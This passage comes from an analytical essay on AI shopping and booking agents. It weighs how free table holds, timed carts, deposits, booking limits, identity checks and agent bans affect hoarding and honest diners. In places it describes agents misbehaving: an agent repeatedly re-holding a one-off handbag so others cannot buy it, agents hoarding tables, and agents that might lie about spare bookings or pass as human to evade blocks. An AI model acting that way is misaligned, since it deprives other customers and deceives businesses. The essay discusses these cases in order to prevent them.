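Neither document proves what an agent will do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can lag behind new rules and can't cover every situation. The Spec also describes only the model, and a product has other controls. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes letting users define what Dots can do on their own, and the company lists custom rules and a separate check before an agent acts. A user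 could presumably write a rule such as "never hold more than one table".

Meta says that Muse shows the user the total for approval before it pays (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*). This safeguard should prevent most unwanted purchases, but a free reservation has no total to approve.

### Why a free hold can escape approval

Asking the user for approval is reasonable mainly when money is involved. Suppose the user has a 10% chance of objecting to the agent's next action, and answering a question is 50 cents' worth of trouble. Before a $100 non-refundable purchase, the expected loss from not asking is $10, so the agent should ask. If the agent is booking a free table that takes five cents' worth of effort to cancel, the expected loss is half a cent, so asking would waste the user's time.

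OpenAI warned that asking users for too many trivial confirmations can get them into the habit of approving everything. Someone who has approved 30 restaurant searches may not notice that the next request is for a $200 fee.

This calculation leaves out costs to other people. In the earlier example of a busy night, a second hold was worth $7.20 to the user, but with a refill chance of 0.6, it would cost other people about $44.

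Requiring the user's approval wouldn't solve the hoarding problem, because the user has no personal reason to refuse. In the RealReal test, limiting the number or length of holds would have helped other shoppers more.

Users' caution with money might lead to more free holds. Sataua cites a survey by *Vogue Business* in which 72% of respondents would not share their card details. An agent without the user's card can't make bookings that require a deposit, but it can still make any number of bookings that don't.

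### What would a signed mandate add?

Payment companies have been working on a more reliable record of what users approve. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in September 2025, uses *mandates*, which are digital documents with a cryptographic signature. The signature lets others check who approved the document and whether anyone has changed it since.

In the original version, an *intent mandate* records what the user wants before the agent shops. It describes the purchase and has an expiry time. It can also name acceptable sellers, require that the purchase be refundable, and specify whether the user must confirm the final cart. A *cart mandate* records the exact items and price, and a *payment mandate* shows the bank or card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

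A signed mandate would work well for a prepaid tasting menu. Suppose the user signs one that lets the agent book a refundable dinner for two on Friday for up to $250, and that expires on Wednesday evening. If the agent buys a $400 non-refundable meal, the bank and the restaurant can see that the user didn't agree to it. With these limits in writing, there would be little need to interpret an instruction like "whatever it takes".

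A free hold involves no payment, so the payment process doesn't require the agent to obtain a mandate. If a booking has a no-show fee, the restaurant takes card details at the time of booking, but any charge comes later. A mandate could record that the user accepted this possible charge, but only if the restaurant's booking system asked for one.

The protocol could itself create a free hold. The seller signs a cart to guarantee its items and price for a limited time. If the seller sets aside a one-off handbag to honor the guarantee, nobody else can buy it while the buyer decides. An agent that kept asking for new signed carts could repeat the RealReal test without its user approving a payment.

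A similar mandate for reservations would be fairly simple to write. It could record how many places the agent may hold for one dinner, the largest fee it may accept, and when it must release the spares. It would be better evidence of the user's wishes than a chat message. But the user's signature isn't evidence that other customers agreed, so holding 20 tables under a mandate would be just as bad for them as holding 20 on an unsigned request.

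### A default for each kind of commitment

An agent needs a default for when nobody has given it more specific instructions. The table compares six common commitments. Its last column is the author's inference from the costs and legal principles above, not a rule from any court, regulator or developer.

| Commitment | Cost to user | Cost to others | Ease of reversal | Default (author's inference) |
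|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking availability | Almost none, unless the site bans the account | Small, but constant checking burdens the site | Nothing to reverse | Go ahead, at a modest rate |
| Joining a waitlist | Almost none | Small if the agent answers offers quickly | Easy | Go ahead, and leave every list once the user has a place |
| One free hold | Almost none | Ordinary, if the user means to come | Easy if the agent can cancel | Go ahead if the user asked for a booking, and tell them at once |
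| Several free holds | Almost none | High when places are scarce | Easy for the user, but a late release may go unused | Don't, unless the user asks and agrees to a limit and an early release time |
| Hold with a fee | The fee, if plans change | As for a free hold | Free only until the deadline | Ask, unless the user has already accepted a fee of that size |
| Non-refundable purchase | The full price | Small if the user comes | Difficult or impossible | Ask, showing the final total and terms |

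The default for several free holds is stricter than agency law would require. A user can clearly authorize three tables, and an agent that then books them is acting within its authority. The extra conditions are there because the holds burden other customers even when the user consents.

There should be an exception for changing a booking. If the user wants to move from one restaurant to another, cancelling the first table before booking the second could leave them with neither, so it seems fine for the agent to hold both for a minute while it switches.

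The default for one free hold is also limited to bookings the user has asked for. An assistant that notices an anniversary in the calendar can offer to book a table, but booking before asking would hold a table on a guess, and on a busy weekend many of those guesses would be wrong.

Under these defaults, users would sometimes lose a table they wanted, because an agent that doesn't wait for approval may book it while theirs is asking about a $50 cancellation fee. Users who want to avoid this can agree in advance to cancellation fees up to a limit, such as $50 per booking, so that the agent only has to ask about larger ones.

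### The Friday dinner again

On Tuesday, a couple ask their agent to arrange dinner for two on Friday. The agent finds three restaurants with tables at half past seven. It sends one message listing the options and any fees, and asks which they prefer. It also asks whether they would accept a cancellation fee at another restaurant if these tables are taken.

Once the couple choose, the agent books one table under the user's real name. If it has to phone, it tells the restaurant at the start of the call that it is an automated assistant. It then sends the couple the time, the fee and the deadline for free cancellation. If the confirmation page fails to load, it checks the user's email and restaurant account for a booking before trying again.

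The agent doesn't hold tables at the other two restaurants. It can check them a few times a day and tell the couple if one is nearly full. If they change their minds on Thursday, it books the new table and immediately cancels the old one.

Without two spare bookings, the couple's chance of having a suitable table is 60% rather than about 94%. They may find on Friday that their table no longer suits them and the other two restaurants are full. In return, they avoid leaving an average of 0.8 tables empty on a busy night, which would cost other people about $116.

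Suppose the couple still want a second table because one of them uses a wheelchair and the first restaurant hasn't confirmed that its lift works. The agent can hold it until six o'clock on Wednesday, tell the second restaurant the booking is tentative, and cancel whichever table the couple don't need as soon as the first restaurant answers.

If the restaurant hasn't replied by six, the agent asks the couple which table to keep. The agent should agree with them on Tuesday which table it will cancel if they don't answer, so that they don't hold both until Friday. Here, the sensible choice is to keep the table they know they can reach.

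On Friday at noon, the agent asks whether they are still going. If one of them is ill, it cancels at once, so that the restaurant has the afternoon to fill the table. Its permission to manage the booking should last until the dinner is over, so that it can still cancel on the day.

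## Which booking rules reduce hoarding, and what do they cost honest customers?

The agent in that example holds one table because its developer and its user want it to. A restaurant can't count on this, since the next booking may come from an agent with other instructions. The restaurant needs rules that work on any customer, and most of them also burden people who intend to come.

### How large must a deposit be?

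A diner pays a deposit when booking and gets it back on arrival, usually as a discount on the bill. A cancellation fee has much the same effect, but the restaurant charges it afterwards.

Take the Friday dinner again, with each restaurant 60% likely to suit the couple and a suitable table worth $30 to them. As before, a third table adds $2.88 of value, or $2.83 after five cents' worth of effort, because there is a 9.6% chance that they will need it. The other 90.4% of the time, the third table goes unused and the couple lose the deposit on it. With a deposit of *D*, the third hold stops paying when

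0.904 × *D* > $2.83

which is true of any deposit above $3.13. The same calculation works for the other holds:

| Hold | Value of the extra choice, less effort | Chance that the table goes unused | Deposit at which the hold stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $17.95 | 40% | $44.88 |
| Second | $7.15 | 76% | $9.41 |
| Third | $2.83 | 90.4% | $3.13 |

A deposit of either $10 or $40 a table would leave the couple with one booking, so the restaurant doesn't need to know its customers' tastes very precisely. The deposit also doesn't have to cover the $115 that an empty table costs on a busy night, because the third hold is worth so little to the couple.

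At least one restaurant charges about this much. In Resy's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud*, an operator named Chen describes a $2.50-per-person booking fee meant to keep out bots, which typically lack valid card details. The couple would pay $5 per booking. If the restaurant keeps the fee whether or not they come, it would still be worth their while to make a second hold there, but not a third.

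Many restaurants charge only customers who neither come nor cancel, which does little to stop a reliable agent from hoarding tables. Suppose the agent fails to cancel one time in 100. The couple would then pay the fee on the third table less than 1% of the time, and the fee would have to exceed $313 before they gave that table up. No-show fees deter people who might forget to cancel, so they will reduce hoarding less as agents take over the cancelling.

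A late-cancellation fee is more useful, provided the deadline is early. Suppose the couple can cancel for free until six o'clock on Wednesday and lose $10 a table after that. The agent can still hold three tables for free until the deadline, but the couple then face the choice in the table above and will keep only one reservation. If everyone in the town with 60 tables did the same, restaurants would get the spare tables back when the chance of refilling each was perhaps 0.9 instead of 0.6, and diners would use 56 tables instead of 44. The fee doesn't help someone who looks for a table on Tuesday night, when the spares are still held and the whole town is full.

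Sotto Sopra, a restaurant in Baltimore, estimated that no-shows and cancellations cost it up to $150,000 a year. It decided to take card details for large parties and charge those who didn't come. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2016) expected the fee to deter most no-shows, except among customers who would rather pay it than come. It made that forecast when the policy was new, so we can't use it to judge how many no-shows the fee prevented.

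Deposits are also hardest on people with little money. A diner who would pay $300 for a suitable table, perhaps only because they are rich, will keep holding a third one until the deposit reaches about $32, so the $10 deposit that stops the Friday couple won't stop this diner. A family saving up for a birthday dinner has to pay the deposit weeks ahead and may lose it if a child falls ill. Customers in Bloom Intelligence's data kept about 81% of their bookings, so a $10 deposit with no free cancellation would cost the average diner about $1.90 per booking. People with unpredictable shifts or poor health would pay a good deal more than that.

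A restaurant could soften this by returning the deposit whenever somebody else takes the table. The couple would then pay only if their table stayed empty, which seems fair. If the chance of refilling the table is 0.6, the deposit needed to stop the second hold rises from $9.41 to about $23.50, so the family has to put down more money in advance but is less likely to lose it. The restaurant could also leave each person's first booking free and charge only for a second one held at the same time. That would spare almost every honest customer, but the restaurant has to know that the second booking exists.

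### Limits on bookings and penalties for no-shows

A limit on overlapping bookings doesn't affect someone who wants only one table. OpenTable's *Terms of Use* allow each person one reservation for personal use per meal time. The company's software enforces part of this rule. OpenTable tells restaurants that diners can't make another booking within two hours either side of the first, and that no other online reservation system does this. An agent with a table at 7:30 on Friday evening therefore can't book a second one on OpenTable between 5:30 and 9:30. It could probably still book one at 10:00, although that would break the terms if both were for dinner.

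The rule also affects some honest customers. A woman who books one table for herself and another for her parents at the same mealtime intends to use both. The rule also hinders customers who want to switch restaurants, unless the platform offers a swap that cancels the old booking the moment it confirms the new one.

OpenTable applies the same limit to waiting lists. This seems stricter than necessary, since joining several lists does little harm if the agent answers offers promptly.

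Human assistants and concierges can apply to OpenTable programmes that may let them make several bookings. A company whose agent books for millions of people is more like a concierge than a diner, so it could suit a similar programme that limits each user to one booking at a time.

Chen's restaurant found single accounts with several reservations in the same week, so it now limits how many one guest can hold within a set period. The limit should hinder a reseller who wants many of its tables. It doesn't stop the couple holding Friday tables at three different restaurants, and it could annoy a regular who eats there every Thursday. Chen reported an improvement, but the restaurant had also introduced the booking fee and identity checks, so it is hard to tell which rule helped.

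OpenTable also penalizes no-shows by suspending an account after four within 12 months, but cancellations made at least 30 minutes ahead don't count. The rule therefore does little to deter late cancellations. A user whose agent books a spare 7:30 table every Friday and cancels it at 6:59 would give back 52 tables a year, most of them probably too late to refill, without being penalized.

The rule is lenient for ordinary diners. At the American no-show rate that Resos found, someone would have to make about 126 bookings in a year to expect four no-shows. Mistakes are possible, since OpenTable relies on reports from restaurants and has the final say in any dispute. The rule is riskier for people who use careless agents, because OpenTable treats an agent's actions as the user's own. If an agent failed to cancel four spare bookings, the user would lose the account, even without knowing about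 the bookings. But the rule may be a weaker deterrent because diners can reserve a table without an account.

A platform could also discourage late releases by counting each one as part of a strike, perhaps a quarter. A late release would have to count for less than a no-show, or a customer who had missed the cancellation deadline would have no reason to cancel.

### Names and identity checks

A per-person booking limit works only if the platform can tell people apart. Resy stops users from adding one credit card to several accounts, and BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Resy also uses two-factor authentication, which typically means sending a code to the user's phone. A correct code is fairly good evidence that somebody controls that phone number, but an agent with access to the user's messages can read the code without the user paying attention.

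Resy also looks for behaviour that no person could manage. Its chief executive told Fox Business that nobody can make 100 reservations within two seconds, and that an automated process scans the site every day for such accounts. This is a sensible way to find resellers, but an agent that makes three bookings for one dinner is harder to detect this way because it is doing roughly what an indecisive couple would do.

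Chen's staff check at the door that the guest's ID matches the name on the booking. This makes a reservation much harder to resell, especially one booked under an invented name. It has no effect on the Friday couple, who used their real name at all three restaurants.

Honest customers may have trouble with identity checks at the door. A tourist may have left their passport at the hotel, a guest may have changed their name since booking, or the person who booked may arrive after the rest of the party. Restaurant staff can accept other evidence, such as the confirmation message or the card that secured the table. A clinic has to be more careful, because a patient without papers who fails the check could lose medical care. It could use patient numbers instead, but resellers might get hold of those too, as British resellers easily did with learner drivers' licence numbers.

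### Waiting periods and confirmation requests

A timed cart needs a different rule, because The RealReal's 20-minute limit restarted each time Muse put an item back in the cart. The shop could make customers wait before holding the same item again. A two-hour wait would leave the item available to other customers for at least 120 of every 140 minutes, or 86% of the time, compared with about 5% with a one-minute gap between holds. With the two-hour wait, an agent would need seven accounts to keep the item off sale continuously.

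Such a rule targets the holding itself, whereas The RealReal's plan to obstruct shopping agents also affects agents that buy things. But the rule hurts people who are slow to check out. A bank may take too long to approve a payment, or a customer with a disability may need more than 20 minutes to fill in the form. If the shop allowed one renewal before the two-hour wait, these customers would have 40 minutes, and the item would still be on sale to others 75% of the time.

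Restaurants more often use confirmation requests. OpenTable sends reminders by email, text and in its app. Baby Bistro gets most of its cancellations after asking diners to confirm, more than a day before the meal. Some of those diners would have cancelled anyway, so this doesn't measure the request's effect.

If a restaurant asks only for confirmation, an agent holding three tables could confirm all three within a second. It would be better to ask, "Are you holding another table for this time?" An agent that follows Anthropic's honesty standard should admit that it is or release the table. The question is easy to ask and requires no identity check, but it won't stop an agent that is willing to lie.

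If the restaurant releases every table whose holder doesn't reply to its message, it will recover more tables, but it will also take some from people who missed the message. Agents rarely miss messages, so the rule would tend to favour their users. The San Francisco hospital that offered earlier appointments through an online portal had a similar problem with older patients and Chinese speakers.

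### Keeping agents out

Some companies exclude outside agents altogether. United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) gives three reasons for the restrictions it announced on 11 November. Sharing a password with an agent can expose personal information. The agent may buy something or spend the customer's air miles by mistake. An agent that checks a customer in could also break federal rules, which require a human to acknowledge that the bags contain no banned substances, such as explosives.

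The last reason supports a narrower rule than the one United adopted, since an agent could book the flight and leave check-in to the passenger. United also has a commercial motive. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Scott Kirby, wants to avoid a new intermediary between the airline and its customers, and that United may cancel any reservation an unauthorized agent makes. Searching for a seat doesn't hold it, but *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) warns that the rule's broad wording could also affect tools that search for seats to buy with miles.

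Delta Air Lines also prevents agents from booking tickets, though Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes The Verge's reporting, gives no reason. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse and blocked the agent after Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026).

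Neither United nor Amazon gave hoarding as a reason, so their decisions aren't evidence that agents were hoarding seats or goods. A ban would still prevent some surplus holds, but only by agents that the company can recognise. This gives developers a reason to make their agents pass for people, since agents that identify themselves are easy to block. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, explains that sites also sometimes block agents because they mistake them for scrapers, programs that copy a site's content.

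Banning agents is hardest on people who can't easily book without one. A restaurant's booking calendar may not work with a blind diner's screen reader. A deaf diner can't simply phone Jeremy King's restaurants for a prime table, and if a restaurant also hangs up on automated voices, that diner needs a friend or a relay service to make the call. A business could offer exemptions, but disabled customers would then have to prove their disability to book dinner. Accepting any agent that gives its user's real name and holds one place would be simpler.

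### Letting approved agents in

Reservation platforms already restrict automated access but leave room for AI tools they approve. In a joint statement against reservation fraud with Tock, another booking platform, Resy says it deactivates rogue accounts, cancels suspicious reservations and blocks bot traffic. But it also lets diners book tables inside ChatGPT. Diners can search for restaurants in Claude, but Resy sends them to its own site or app to complete the booking. OpenTable's terms similarly prohibit AI tools, including assistants that work through a user's browser, "except as expressly authorized by OpenTable".

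These companies are therefore banning unapproved access, but AI companies can get approval by making an agreement with them. A platform can identify bookings made through an approved connection and set conditions for using it, such as one live booking per user, an early release time and a working way to cancel. So far, approval doesn't guarantee such conditions, since ChatGPT can make a reservation but can't cancel it.

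Approval may also depend more on money than on conduct. Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme, according to reporting that Slashdot quotes. Meta has made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, but a small developer with a well-behaved agent may be unable to negotiate with dozens of companies. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has opened its network of storefronts to AI agents more generally.

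Cloudflare, which protects websites and manages their traffic, wants sites to recognise agents and hold individual users accountable. Its *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) points out that a site sees the intermediary agent but not the user behind it. One remedy is a Hashed User ID, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. A hash is a code calculated from other data and meant to be hard to reverse. The ID lets a site act against one abusive user without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. A restaurant platform could presumably also use it to notice that one Muse user holds three tables.

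Cloudflare argues that blocking will stop being practical once agents make up most web traffic. It has given no date, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it sells tools for managing such traffic. But a point from one of its earlier posts applies well to reservations: "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." A restaurant should prefer a bot that books one table and cancels in advance to a person who books three and forgets to cancel two.

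Cloudflare (2025) announced work with Visa, Mastercard and American Express, which backs Resy, on ways for merchants to recognise trusted agents. Restaurants can use these to identify the agent making a booking, but they would still need to find out whether the user already has a table elsewhere.

### One live booking across rival platforms

A limit on overlapping reservations is easiest to enforce inside the agent company. ChatGPT books through Resy, OpenTable and Yelp, so OpenAI could keep a record of each user's reservations and refuse to make overlapping ones, without the platforms having to share data with each other. OpenAI would miss tables that the user booked by hand or through Muse, but it would stop its own agent from holding three tables at once on three platforms.

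To catch the rest, the platforms would need a shared way to recognise a diner. Giving Resy and OpenTable the same code for each person would let them compare bookings, but they could also build up a record of where that person eats. Separate codes would give diners more privacy but prevent the platforms from matching bookings. Pseudonyms could also defeat the matching, since a user with three of them could hold three tables. Cloudflare's identity service, which gives users a permanent web address that they can assign to several agents, lets them remain pseudonymous, according to Fortune (2026).

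Hashing phone numbers doesn't solve this. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a computer that tried a billion a second would get through them all in ten seconds. Anyone who had the list and knew the hashing method could find out whose numbers were on it. If the hash also used a secret key, only someone with the key could do this.

Cryptography offers a more private design. Suppose an issuer checks once that each diner is a real person, then signs one random number per diner for Friday evening without seeing the number. To book a table, the agent gives the diner's number to the platform, which checks the signature and looks for the number on a list shared with its rivals. If the number is already there, the platform refuses the booking. Otherwise, it adds the number and removes it if the diner cancels. The rivals would share only random numbers, not names or phone numbers.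 PACT, a proposed protocol that Search Engine Journal describes, has the related aim of establishing trust in agents without forced logins or invasive tracking.

Even this design needs an identity check at the start, so it could exclude the same people as a check at the restaurant door. It also requires cooperation between rivals, who have a poor record of it. In 2019, OpenTable restricted the sharing of guest data with SevenRooms, a competing system, and said it was protecting diners' privacy, according to Fortune (2019). The change angered some restaurateurs who used both systems. Privacy was a reasonable concern, but the restriction also put a competitor at a disadvantage.

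Under a limit of one table per person, the Friday couple could still hold two tables for the same dinner, one in each name. To prevent this, a platform could ask for the names of everyone in the party, but it would then collect data about people who had never booked anything.
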